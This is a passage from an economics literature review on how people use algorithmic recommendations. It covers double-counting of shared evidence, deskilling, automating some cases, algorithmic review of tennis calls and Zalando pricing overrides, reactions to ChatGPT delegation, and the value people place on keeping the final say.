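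Cover can also make a judge too lenient. If the recommendation makes her disregard 2 of the 3 units of real harm as well, her cut-off rises to 50%, and she releases people whom society would want her to jail. Kentucky's increase in leniency therefore improved welfare only if judges had been too strict and the recommendations did not overcorrect. McLaughlin and Spiess likewise note that, in their model, if the decider and the designer weigh errors differently from the start, greater adherence can improve decisions by the designer's standard, even though those decisions reflect less of what the decider knows.

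The same holds if the decider uses her information badly, as most judges did in the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied. Those judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, so fear of blame did not make them follow the algorithm closely.

 

The protection from blame that an algorithm's recommendation provides also weakens one of a judge's reasons to examine a case carefully. If she follows a recommendation to release someone and the release goes wrong, she faces little blame, even if a closer look would have revealed the risk.

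### Counting the same evidence twice

A decision-maker who fears no blame and only wants to be right may still follow an algorithm too closely. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the double-counting of shared evidence. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 units a week, and a customer survey points to 130. If the two figures are equally reliable, the manager's best forecast is 115. An AI that has read the same survey reports 130. Its report adds no new information, so the forecast should stay at 115. But a manager who treats it as a third source averages 100, 130 and 130 and gets 120.

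For squared errors and several related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues show that

gain from AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is how much the person's expected loss would fall if she combined the AI's report perfectly with what she already knew. The behavioural penalty is the average loss caused by the difference between her actual decisions and those ideal ones. In the sales example, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is positive, so the AI makes her forecasts worse.

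An AI's marginal value can be much larger or smaller than its value when used alone. In one example from the paper, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, using separate evidence. If only one flag is available, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. An AI that would change no treatment by itself could therefore be very valuable alongside the doctor. If the AI had read the same scan as the doctor, its flag would raise the chance of disease far less.

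Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If an AI draws on 100 pieces of evidence and the doctor knows 67 of them, the overlap is 67%. The researchers argue that this share stays roughly constant as AI improves, if newer systems draw more evidence at random from the same pool. The share can change if the AI gains access to new sensors, or if doctors stop reading records that the AI reads for them.

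As the AI improves, the best arrangement follows one of three patterns. The table uses the paper's illustrative settings, in which the person's evidence is as informative as her starting beliefs. It gives the AI's strength as a multiple of the person's, measured by precision (the inverse of the error variance).

| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Person with AI | Person with AI | AI alone, above 1.55 |
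| 67% | Person alone, below 0.68 | Person with AI, from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI alone, above 1.10 |
| 85% | Person alone, below 1 | AI alone | AI alone |

At 67% overlap, an AI half as informative as the person slightly increases her expected squared error. If she used it perfectly, the error would fall from 0.500 to 0.483, but double-counting adds 0.024, bringing it to 0.507. Below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new to her.

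In all three patterns, a strong enough AI eventually does better alone than with the person. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable, but their result holds only if people keep double-counting however good the AI becomes. If the person updates optimally, the AI's report never hurts her, and she never does worse than the AI alone because she can add whatever information it lacks. The result also requires the AI to have access to enough evidence. At 45% overlap, if the accessible records run out before the AI is 1.55 times as informative as the person, she still does better with its help than either would alone.

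The model is therefore not a forecast that experts will become redundant. Its thresholds depend on an overlap that Amin and colleagues leave to others to measure. People may also learn to allow for shared evidence, perhaps if they see a list of the algorithm's inputs like the one Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their forecasters.

### Effort and skill

So far the decider's own information has been fixed, but she often has to make an effort to get it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an organisation that can give the final say to a person or an AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better, but the organisation may also need the person to find out which option is best. A good algorithm gives her less reason to find out, since the decision will probably turn out well anyway.

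A hypothetical loan officer shows how this can lower accuracy. She can investigate each case, and she follows the algorithm unless she learns the right answer. A correct decision gives her a utility of 1, and the effort needed to learn the answer with probability *e* reduces her utility by *e*²/4. If the algorithm is right with probability *q*, learning the answer raises her chance of being correct by 1 − *q*, so she chooses *e* = 2(1 − *q*).

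| Algorithm correct | Chance she learns the answer | Correct decisions out of 100 | Her effort cost over 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 92 | 16 |
| 70% | 60% | 88 | 9 |
| 80% | 40% | 88 | 4 |
| 90% | 20% | 92 | 1 |

Improving the algorithm from 60% to 80% reduces correct decisions from 92 to 88. The officer is still better off, because she saves 12 units of effort and loses 4 units' worth of correct decisions. Society is worse off if a correct decision is worth more than three times as much to everyone together as it is to her. That seems plausible when mistakes fall mainly on borrowers or defendants.

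Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an organisation that wants a person to make an effort is more likely to give her the final say and to invest less in making the AI reliable. It may also choose a biased AI, because she has more reason to investigate if she dislikes the fallback. Dell'Acqua applies similar logic to attention, and Agarwal and colleagues measured a loss of effort in fact-checking.

Less practice may also erode the skill itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the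 three months after. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could account for some of the fall.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The experiment covers one short session, so it shows weaker learning, not the loss of an established skill.

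Comparing assisted with unassisted decisions in the first few months would miss both effects, because the harm appears later, when the algorithm fails or is given an unfamiliar case and the person has to decide without it.

### Recommendations designed around people's mistakes

If people follow, ignore and combine recommendations imperfectly, a designer can allow for this from the start. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) cite a review of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles. To test whether different recommendations would help, McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which 1,083 participants each made 25 hiring decisions.

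The participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Someone using only the role, or only the personality type, could get at most 76% of decisions right. Participants could see how role, type and ability were related, and they earned a $2 bonus if their decision on one randomly chosen applicant was correct.

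McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to one of four recommendation rules or to no recommendations at all.

| Rule | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | None | None | None | None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | None | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |
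| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |

The predictive rule recommends what an algorithm should do if it decides alone. People who received it did better than unassisted people but only matched the algorithm. People who received the complementary rule did better than the algorithm and everyone else. The two rules differ only for type-E applicants. At least half of these applicants were good, but only because the engineers raised the average. Fewer than half of those in sales and communications were good, so the complementary rule recommends against hiring type E. That recommendation is wrong for the engineers, but it does little harm if participants know that engineers are always good and hire them anyway.

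Complementary triage should have worked best, since a perfect reasoner using it would make only one mistake in 25. Participants did slightly worse with it than with the complementary rule, although the difference was not statistically significant. McLaughlin and Spiess think people may do worse when a rule is too complex.

The experiment shows that a designer can outperform automation while leaving people the final say, at least when those people know where their own information is better. The conditions were unusually favourable because participants could see exactly how reliable each piece of information was and nobody would sue or criticise them for departing from the algorithm.

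Designers rarely know what private information people have. McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from the mistakes people make without an algorithm. In a hiring example, suppose that hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one. Among past applicants with the same characteristics, if at least half of those whom managers hired turned out badly, the algorithm recommends against hiring. If at least half of those whom managers rejected would have been good, it recommends hiring. If neither condition holds, it gives no recommendation. If both hold, it gives the recommendation with the larger guaranteed improvement.

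This rule cannot do worse on average than unassisted people if two assumptions hold. First, people must be at least as likely to follow a recommendation that corrects a mistake as one that creates a mistake. If they follow bad advice twice as often as good advice, the designer should raise the cut-off from a half to two-thirds. Second, when people ignore the algorithm or it makes no recommendation, they must decide at least as well as they did without it. They may decide worse if having the algorithm has made them less careful or less skilled.

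## Letting the algorithm decide some cases or reverse human decisions

If people use an algorithm's advice badly, the designer can improve the advice, as in the hiring experiment, let the algorithm decide some cases (selective automation), or let it reverse human decisions (algorithmic review). With either of the last two, the designer has to predict how people will make their remaining decisions, since their behaviour may change once the algorithm has some of the power.

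### When to automate a case

Agarwal and colleagues base this prediction on a single function. Suppose an algorithm gives a calibrated probability *x* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* answers correctly. An algorithm that gave the likelier answer would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the case if

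*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise leave it to the person.

In a fact-checking experiment, people who saw the algorithm give a probability of 0.5 were right 62% of the time. The algorithm alone would have been right 50% of the time, so the designer should let the person decide. At a probability of 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time and the algorithm would have been right 81% of the time, so the designer should let the algorithm decide.

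Someone who combines the evidence perfectly never does worse than the algorithm, so automation raises accuracy only where people wrongly depart from the algorithm.

Xu's rule for delegating a case requires the designer to know the decider's threshold and the quality of her private signal. The designer needs neither to estimate *V*(*x*), which measures the combined effect of private information, mistakes, preferences and reduced effort. A designer can estimate it by showing people calibrated probabilities and checking their answers, but this requires learning the right answer in each case, which a lender cannot do for applicants it refused.

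The designer can also use *V* to decide how much of the algorithm's estimate to reveal. Suppose half the cases have an estimate of 0.24 and half 0.81. People who see the exact figures get about 73% of the first group and 79% of the second right, or 76% overall. If the designer instead reported the average, about 0.53, for every case, they would get only about 63% right. Exact figures work better here because *V* is convex (its graph curves upwards). If people made much less effort whenever the algorithm seemed confident, *V* could curve downwards in places, and hiding some of the estimates would then be better.

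These comparisons assume that *V* does not depend on the disclosure policy. A person who sees 0.7 must be equally accurate whether the algorithm's own estimate was 0.7 or the designer had merged equal numbers of cases at 0.5 and 0.9. The assumption can fail if the person and the algorithm have the same information. Someone who knows exactly what the algorithm knows is right half the time when 0.5 is the algorithm's own estimate, but she is always right when 0.5 stands for an equal mix of cases at 0 and 1, because she can tell them apart.

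### Five policies for checking facts

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They got 73.5% of the statements right, and GPT-4o alone would have got 73.3%. But people did better than GPT-4o when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was more confident.

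Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design policies and predict their accuracy. In September 2024 they tested five policies on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm if confident, otherwise people | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Algorithm if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for their cases, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
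| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three values: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but together the errors were somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, and one matters for policy. The method predicted that showing people the exact probability would raise accuracy by 6.2 points if they had to make every decision, but the actual gain was 3.5 points. A likely reason is that people also found the statements easier when GPT-4o was confident about them, so they did better without its help than the method predicted. This is a small violation of the assumption about *V*.

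Dividing the cases between the algorithm and people improved accuracy more than showing people the algorithm's estimates. Once the algorithm had decided the cases it could predict with high confidence, showing people its estimates for the rest added 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An estimate near 0.5 gives a person little information. People still contributed, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation.

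The first policy also takes more of people's time than the second. People spent about 45 seconds on each statement when they decided everything and saw exact probabilities. Averaged over all statements, including automated ones, they spent 20 seconds under the first policy and 16 under the second, which automates a slightly wider range of cases. If the 0.2-point gain is real, the first policy's extra four seconds per statement are worthwhile only if an additional correct answer is worth more than about half an hour of a fact-checker's time.

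Participants did worse than the algorithm even though they could see its answer, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In a model of how participants combined the evidence, correcting their overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimate raised it by only 0.1. Earlier work found the opposite in professional radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI and showed no overconfidence in themselves, so a hospital could not use a *V* measured on amateur fact-checkers to decide which scans to automate.

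Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether it would help to ask people for their own probabilities and combine them with the AI's in a statistical model. This reached 75.3%, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases. The method of asking forecasters for an adjustment, described earlier, may help more where people's information matters even when the algorithm is confident.

### When the algorithm improves

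Because *V* describes people's responses, a designer can use it to estimate a new algorithm's effect without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, on a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
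| Best division of the cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but involving them would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In most of those cases, they would be only slightly more likely than Sol to be right. Compared with full automation, requiring a person to make every decision would have raised accuracy slightly with GPT-4o but would lower it by 3.4 points with Sol.

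Even the small remaining role for people may be too large. The calculation uses the *V* measured in 2024, when participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Sol can search the web too, so people probably have less to add when it is uncertain. Sol's accuracy is also probably higher than the table shows, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked by hand came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

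The figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad. A designer can apply the same method to another measurable outcome, such as a loss that counts a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm. The participants also wanted the same thing as the designer, apart from the effort, and the statements were politically neutral. If the deciders' preferences differed from the designer's, *V* would include the effects of that difference, but the designer would still have to justify the choice of whose standard of a correct decision to use.

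### How review changed tennis officials' calls

Officials who know that the algorithm may overturn their decisions might take less care because it will catch their mistakes, or more care because a reversal is embarrassing. They might also favour whichever error causes them less trouble. In the November 2026 version of their tennis study, Almog and colleagues separate these responses in a setting where private information hardly matters.

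The study covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 from before players could challenge calls and 589 from after. Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before it could be used to overturn calls, so the same measurements are available for both periods. The researchers combined these measurements with records of challenges to reconstruct the officials' original calls, and checked their method against video.

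Officials began to call more close balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

Officials probably lean toward calling doubtful balls in because a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. If the official calls it out and it was in, the call has already stopped play, and the umpire must judge whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so an official who cared only about avoiding reversals would probably have leaned toward calling doubtful balls out.

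After a reversal during a match, officials also shifted their calls away from the type of error they had just made. The shift was 8.9 points larger for one more reversed "out" call than for one more reversed "in" call. This supports the explanation, although players choose when to challenge, so reversals are not random.

Officials showed no overall sign of becoming careless under review. Their first calls on balls within 100 mm of the line were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often (standard error 0.8). Errors rose by 7.3 points on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, but fell by about 2.3 points on slower shots within 100 mm.

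Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the matches without challenges are few and mostly earlier. One measure of the shift is the change in the error rate just outside the line minus the change just inside it. This is 14.5 points across all matches. Among tournaments observed both with and without challenges, it is 10.2 points, but this sample is smaller and the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence from within matches doesn't depend on comparing matches with and without challenges, which makes a real change in behaviour more likely.

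Major League Baseball introduced a system for challenging umpires' ball and strike calls in 2026, and Almog and colleagues cite two studies of it from that year. Michopoulos and colleagues found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when challenges put more pressure on one kind of call than the other. Lee and colleagues found that umpires briefly adjusted their calls on close pitches after the system overturned a call or a player asked for a review. Both findings fit the tennis results, and the second suggests that some of the adjustment is short-lived.

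### What review is worth

Almog and colleagues show how far wrong a tournament can go if it decides whether to buy Hawk-Eye by counting how many of its officials' current errors the system would correct. The table gives errors per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
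| First-call errors with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Errors left after correction, if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Errors left after correction, with officials' actual calls | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

A tournament that expected officials to make calls as before would predict that review removes 3.68 errors per 100 calls, but it removes 4.86 with the calls officials actually made. If all remaining errors are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the tournament can justify spending about 32% more on review than that prediction suggests.

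The conclusion reverses if mistaken "in" calls are much worse than mistaken "out" calls. Compared with the buyer's prediction, the officials' response leaves 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls. The response therefore makes review less valuable than predicted once a mistaken "in" call costs more than about four times as much as a mistaken "out" call. Suppose a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000, a mistaken "out" call costs $400, and the system costs $50,000 per court for a week with 625 close calls. The system is then worth buying under the simple calculation, but not under the one that allows for officials' behaviour.

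Corrections also have a cost of their own. Almog and colleagues write the loss from each initial mistake of type *j* as

(1 − *η*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ + *η*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

where *η*ⱼ is the share of those mistakes that review corrects, *w*ⱼ is the loss from an uncorrected mistake and *k*ⱼ is the cost of the remedy. A replayed point is a remedy, but a player who was about to win the rally may lose the replay. If the remedy costs as much as the mistake, reversing a call gains nothing. Review then helps only by improving the first calls, which here contain about 1.4 fewer errors per 100. If the remedy costs more than the mistake, each reversal does harm, even though the record now shows the right decision. That could happen if a lender reversed an approval after the borrower had spent the money.

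The 32% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for other systems. It is based on raw error rates, and the fall in first-call errors is smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between matches. Even without a precise figure, the general point holds that testing a review system on old decisions misses any change in the decisions people make once the system is running. That change can be large enough to change the conclusion about whether the system helps.

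### Blocking a decision before it takes effect

A designer can avoid most remedy costs by reviewing decisions before anyone acts on them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studies this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country, and managers can override it with a lower price. The managers follow fashion trends that the algorithm's data may miss, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts to each market.

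The researchers used the company's own forecasts to tell useful overrides from harmful ones. They ranked the overrides by the difference between the profit margin expected at the manager's price and the margin expected at the algorithm's price.

The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, all with overrides in the lower half of the ranking. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the overrides in a randomly chosen part of this sample. Sales of the affected products fell by 65%, but profit rose substantially, with the largest increase where the forecast had been worst.

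The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides in the treated group. Among products that managers had repriced, blocking cut revenue by 38% and had no clear effect on profit overall. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit by about 32%, while blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to raise it by about 10%, though this increase could be due to chance.

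Zalando would therefore do better to block only the overrides that are forecast to do poorly than to accept or reject them all. The bail study found that judges' past records were too noisy to sort good overriders from bad ones reliably. Ranking individual decisions avoids that problem, at least where the designer can forecast the result of each one. But the ranking relies on the algorithm's model of the market, and a manager's best idea might be one that the algorithm's data cannot support.

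The managers in the first experiment did not know about it, so they had no reason to change what they proposed. If the screen were permanent, they might become more careful, or they might learn to propose only discounts that the algorithm is likely to accept. In the second case, the company would lose the knowledge that the overrides were meant to bring in.

Profit is also a poor guide to social welfare. Overrides at Zalando can only lower a price, and blocking them in the second experiment raised the prices of the affected products by around 14%. For shoppers who bought anyway, the increase is a transfer to the company. But sales fell by 39%, and some of the shoppers who didn't buy valued the item at more than it cost to supply. Blocking an unprofitable discount can therefore reduce total welfare. Huelden and colleagues measured only the company's results, so they cannot show how often this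 happened.

### When the other side knows an AI is deciding

Overrides can also change how people other than the decider behave. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested this in five standard two-player games with 2,905 participants. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player. That player still received the money, so treating the AI less generously left a person with less.

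The experiment had three arrangements. In the first, ChatGPT took over the supported player's decision at random half the time. In the second, the supported player chose whether to delegate. In both, the partner made one decision for facing a human and another for facing the AI. In the third, the supported player could also delegate, but the partner had to make a single decision without knowing whether they faced a human or the AI. Within each arrangement, some participants could personalise the AI by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

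People behaved worse towards the AI than towards a human in every game. When choosing whether to trust the other player with money, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted the AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. In a game where the players did best by independently making the same choice, the share who picked the most common option fell from 69% to 60%. Participants also offered less when dividing a sum of money. Afterwards, they said they expected the AI to be less cooperative than a human, and that they cared less about equality when the AI was deciding.

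An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated the loss by matching players' decisions in a simulation. Expected payoffs were 6% lower on average when players were dealing with the AI, ranging from 3% lower in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% lower in the game about dividing money. This loss comes from how other people respond, so a designer who only compared the AI's choices with the ones it replaced would miss it.

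Responses were worse whether ChatGPT had taken over at random or the other player had chosen to delegate, and personalising the AI made no difference. But when partners could not tell whether they faced a person or the AI, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they knew that delegation was possible and expected others to use it. Supported players delegated 41% of their decisions here, compared with 38% when the partner could respond to the delegation. Knowing that an AI had made a particular decision therefore lowered payoffs more than knowing that it might have.

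The games were single encounters between strangers over small sums, and people may be less wary of AI now than when the paper's first version appeared in January 2024. But familiarity alone may not remove the effect, since participants who had already used ChatGPT did not show a significantly smaller drop in payoffs. Dvorak and colleagues also measured only the immediate response. People who met the same AI repeatedly and found that it cooperated might come to trust it.

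### Why a small chance of a human can matter

Many automated decisions depend on what the affected person tells the system, such as how a loan applicant describes their business or an insurance applicant describes their health. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, shows in a theoretical model that having some chance that a human will decide instead can keep these reports informative.

In the model, the affected person has private information and sends a cheap-talk message. They want the most favourable decision whatever the truth is. With some probability, an algorithm responds according to a fixed rule. Otherwise, a human works out what the message implies and chooses the action that is best for the designer.

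Under full automation, the designer cannot count on learning anything from people's messages. If the rule rewards one message more than the others, everyone sends that one. If it rewards all messages equally, people may tell the truth, but they could just as well answer at random. The designer can therefore be sure only of what it could achieve by ignoring the messages.

Suppose instead that half of the cases go to a human. Applicants are either strong or weak, and decisions run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most favourable. The algorithm gives 1 to anyone who says "strong" and 0 to anyone who says "weak". Applicants will keep using both messages only if the two are equally attractive, so the human has to cancel out the algorithm by giving 0 to "strong" and 1 to "weak". She will do that only if strong applicants all say "weak" and weak applicants all say "strong", in which case the messages fully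 reveal who is strong.

In this example the human gets every case right and the algorithm gets every case wrong. That would be a bad way to run a lender, but the algorithm's rule needs to be less perverse as automation increases. To balance the human's response, the gap between the algorithm's decisions on the two messages has to be (1 − *χ*)/*χ*, where *χ* is the share of automated cases. The gap is 1 when half the cases are automated, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The algorithm can then use the information in the messages by responding with outcomes that applicants like about equally but the designer does not, such as a guaranteed middling score and a gamble between a very high and a very low one.

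Full automation is therefore never optimal for a designer who wants the best guaranteed result, although the automated share can be as close to 100% as the designer likes. Even if the human decides no better than the algorithm on the same information, the chance that she will decide a case can improve the information that both receive, a benefit that comparisons of accuracy leave out.

The guarantee covers only outcomes in which people send at least two different messages. The human's presence cannot prevent everyone from sending the same one. The model also assumes that the human interprets each message perfectly and that applicants anticipate how she will do so, which is a strong assumption about applicants who encounter the system only once. An appeals officer who approved whatever the algorithm had done would provide none of the benefit.

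The guarantee also covers only the designer's payoff, and the affected person may be worse off. In one of Iakovlev's numerical examples, an insurer's payoff rises from about 0.21 without communication to at least 0.23 with it, while the applicant's falls from 0.67 to 0.30. The information that improves the insurer's decisions raises the premium the average applicant pays. The two payoffs are on different scales, so adding them up would mean little.

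## What it is worth to have the final say

An override can prevent errors and still leave someone worse off, because people may mind losing the final say. In the welfare formula, that loss belongs in D, the decider's net benefit from the arrangement. The loss is hard to measure because "agency" can mean at least four things, and measures of accuracy already include some of them.

### Four things called agency

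An investor who picks her own funds may have several reasons not to hand the job to a robo-adviser. She may know something the software doesn't, such as that she will need the money for a house next year. She may enjoy reading about companies, or want to get better at investing, which takes practice. She may also want the decision about her savings to be hers, even if the software would make the same one.

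| What she gains by deciding | Does a measure of accuracy count it? | What to add to the error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcomes from her own knowledge | Yes, if "correct" means correct by her own aims | Nothing |
| Learning | Only if the study lasts long enough to include her later decisions | Any later improvement the study missed |
| Enjoyment of the activity | No | Her enjoyment, minus the effort |
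| The final say itself | No | Its whole value |

If a robo-adviser locks up money that an investor needs to buy a house, that loss already counts as one of its errors. Adding a further sum because the override ignored what she knew would count the same loss twice.

Enjoyment and the final say are separate because a person can have either without the other. The investor could research companies for fun and let the software place every trade. Or she could approve the software's plan with one tap, which gives her the final say and none of the work.

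*Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* finds that autonomy raises workers' performance, even apart from letting them pick tasks that suit them. That gain is already in their output, so a designer who has measured output should not count it again as a separate benefit.

If researchers surveyed the investor on what she would pay to keep control, her answer would cover all four benefits, so they could not safely add it to an accuracy figure. To measure the value of the final say alone, an experiment has to remove the other three benefits.

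### Paying to stay in charge

One way to measure the value of the right to decide is to compare the same gamble with and without it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired each principal, who started with the right, with an agent who could receive it. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into making it succeed. The principal stated which project and effort she would choose if she kept the right, and the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over. If the agent put in exactly that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

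Bartling and colleagues then offered the principal the two resulting gambles with no decision attached, and measured the sure sum she considered equal to each. On average, the gamble she had demanded for delegating was worth about 17% more to her than the one she would have had if she kept control, so she had wanted that much extra to give up the right. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the agent's earnings cannot explain the difference, because they affect both valuations. Doubts about the agent cannot explain it either, because the right changed hands only if the agent met the minimum she had set.

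People may also keep control because they are overconfident, and Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured overconfidence separately in *The Control Premium*. According to the 2012 working-paper version, participants previewed quiz questions and estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer each one correctly. They then chose whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer to one question or on the partner's answer to another. Everyone took the quiz either way, so enjoying it was no reason to bet on oneself.

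People who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Participants' own estimates, which were somewhat overconfident, implied a rate of 56.3%, but they bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, the implied rate was 53.8% and the actual rate was 65.8%. Another group, who saw the questions instead of the estimates while choosing, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Seeing the estimates may have made people less willing to pay for control, although the group that saw the questions never stated its beliefs and could have been more overconfident.

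In the published article, participants bet on themselves rather than a partner to answer a quiz question correctly in 64.9% of decisions. They would have done so in 56.4% if they had maximized expected earnings given their beliefs. On average, they gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control, but individuals differed widely. By the more cautious of two methods in the working paper, 18 of the 69 participants with consistent choices paid for control, 6 paid to avoid it, and 45 did neither.

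Participants might also have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partner and disliked the uncertainty. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some groups how confident the partner was, and told one group the partner's earlier quiz score and how often other people had answered the question correctly. The average premium per person did not fall, but in the best-informed group the gap between actual choices and those implied by beliefs shrank to 0.4 percentage points. They attribute this largely to a few participants who kept betting on their partner, but uncertainty may still explain part of the premium.

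### Giving control to an algorithm

In these two studies, the alternative to deciding for oneself was letting another person decide. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a computer algorithm instead. Fifty participants chose between pairs of shapes, gaining £10 for a right answer in some rounds and losing £10 for a wrong one in others. The right answers were random, so nobody could expect to do better than 50%. After practising, participants could delegate each choice to the algorithm. The screen showed its success rate and its fee, which they paid only if it chose correctly.

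Delegating offered more money in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only about 29% of all rounds. They kept the choice in 47% of the rounds where delegating offered more money, and delegated in only 5% of the rounds where it did not.

A participant who is right half the time can expect £5 from a round with a possible gain. On average, participants were indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the algorithm offered an expected £8.15, a premium of £3.15. Allowing for their overconfidence reduced the premium to £2.50. In rounds with a possible loss, the premium was £3.53, so the fear of regretting a bad choice did not make them more willing to delegate.

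These amounts are face values. Participants received the average of ten randomly chosen rounds, so £10 on the screen in a round was worth at most £1 in pay. Keeping control cost them about 70p over the whole session. People who accept that loss in a laboratory might not give up a quarter of the return on a pension to keep control.

The experiment rules out learning as a motive, because participants saw no results once they could delegate. The evidence against enjoyment is weaker, since clicking on a shape may be more fun than watching a message that the algorithm is choosing. Some participants may also have disliked paying a fee.

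It also helps assess another explanation, that people dislike being subject to someone else's will. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening in which people kept authority at a cost, apparently because they did not want to be overruled. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Neri and Rommeswinkel's finding that people prefer others not to affect their payoff. But the shape-choosing algorithm had no aims of its own and drew on decisions fixed before the session, so the premium in that study suggests that people will pay for control even when no other person would overrule them. The studies differ too much to show whether people would pay more when another person could overrule them.

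### What people want AI to do for them

Outside the laboratory, people's wish to keep a decision depends on what the decision is about. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

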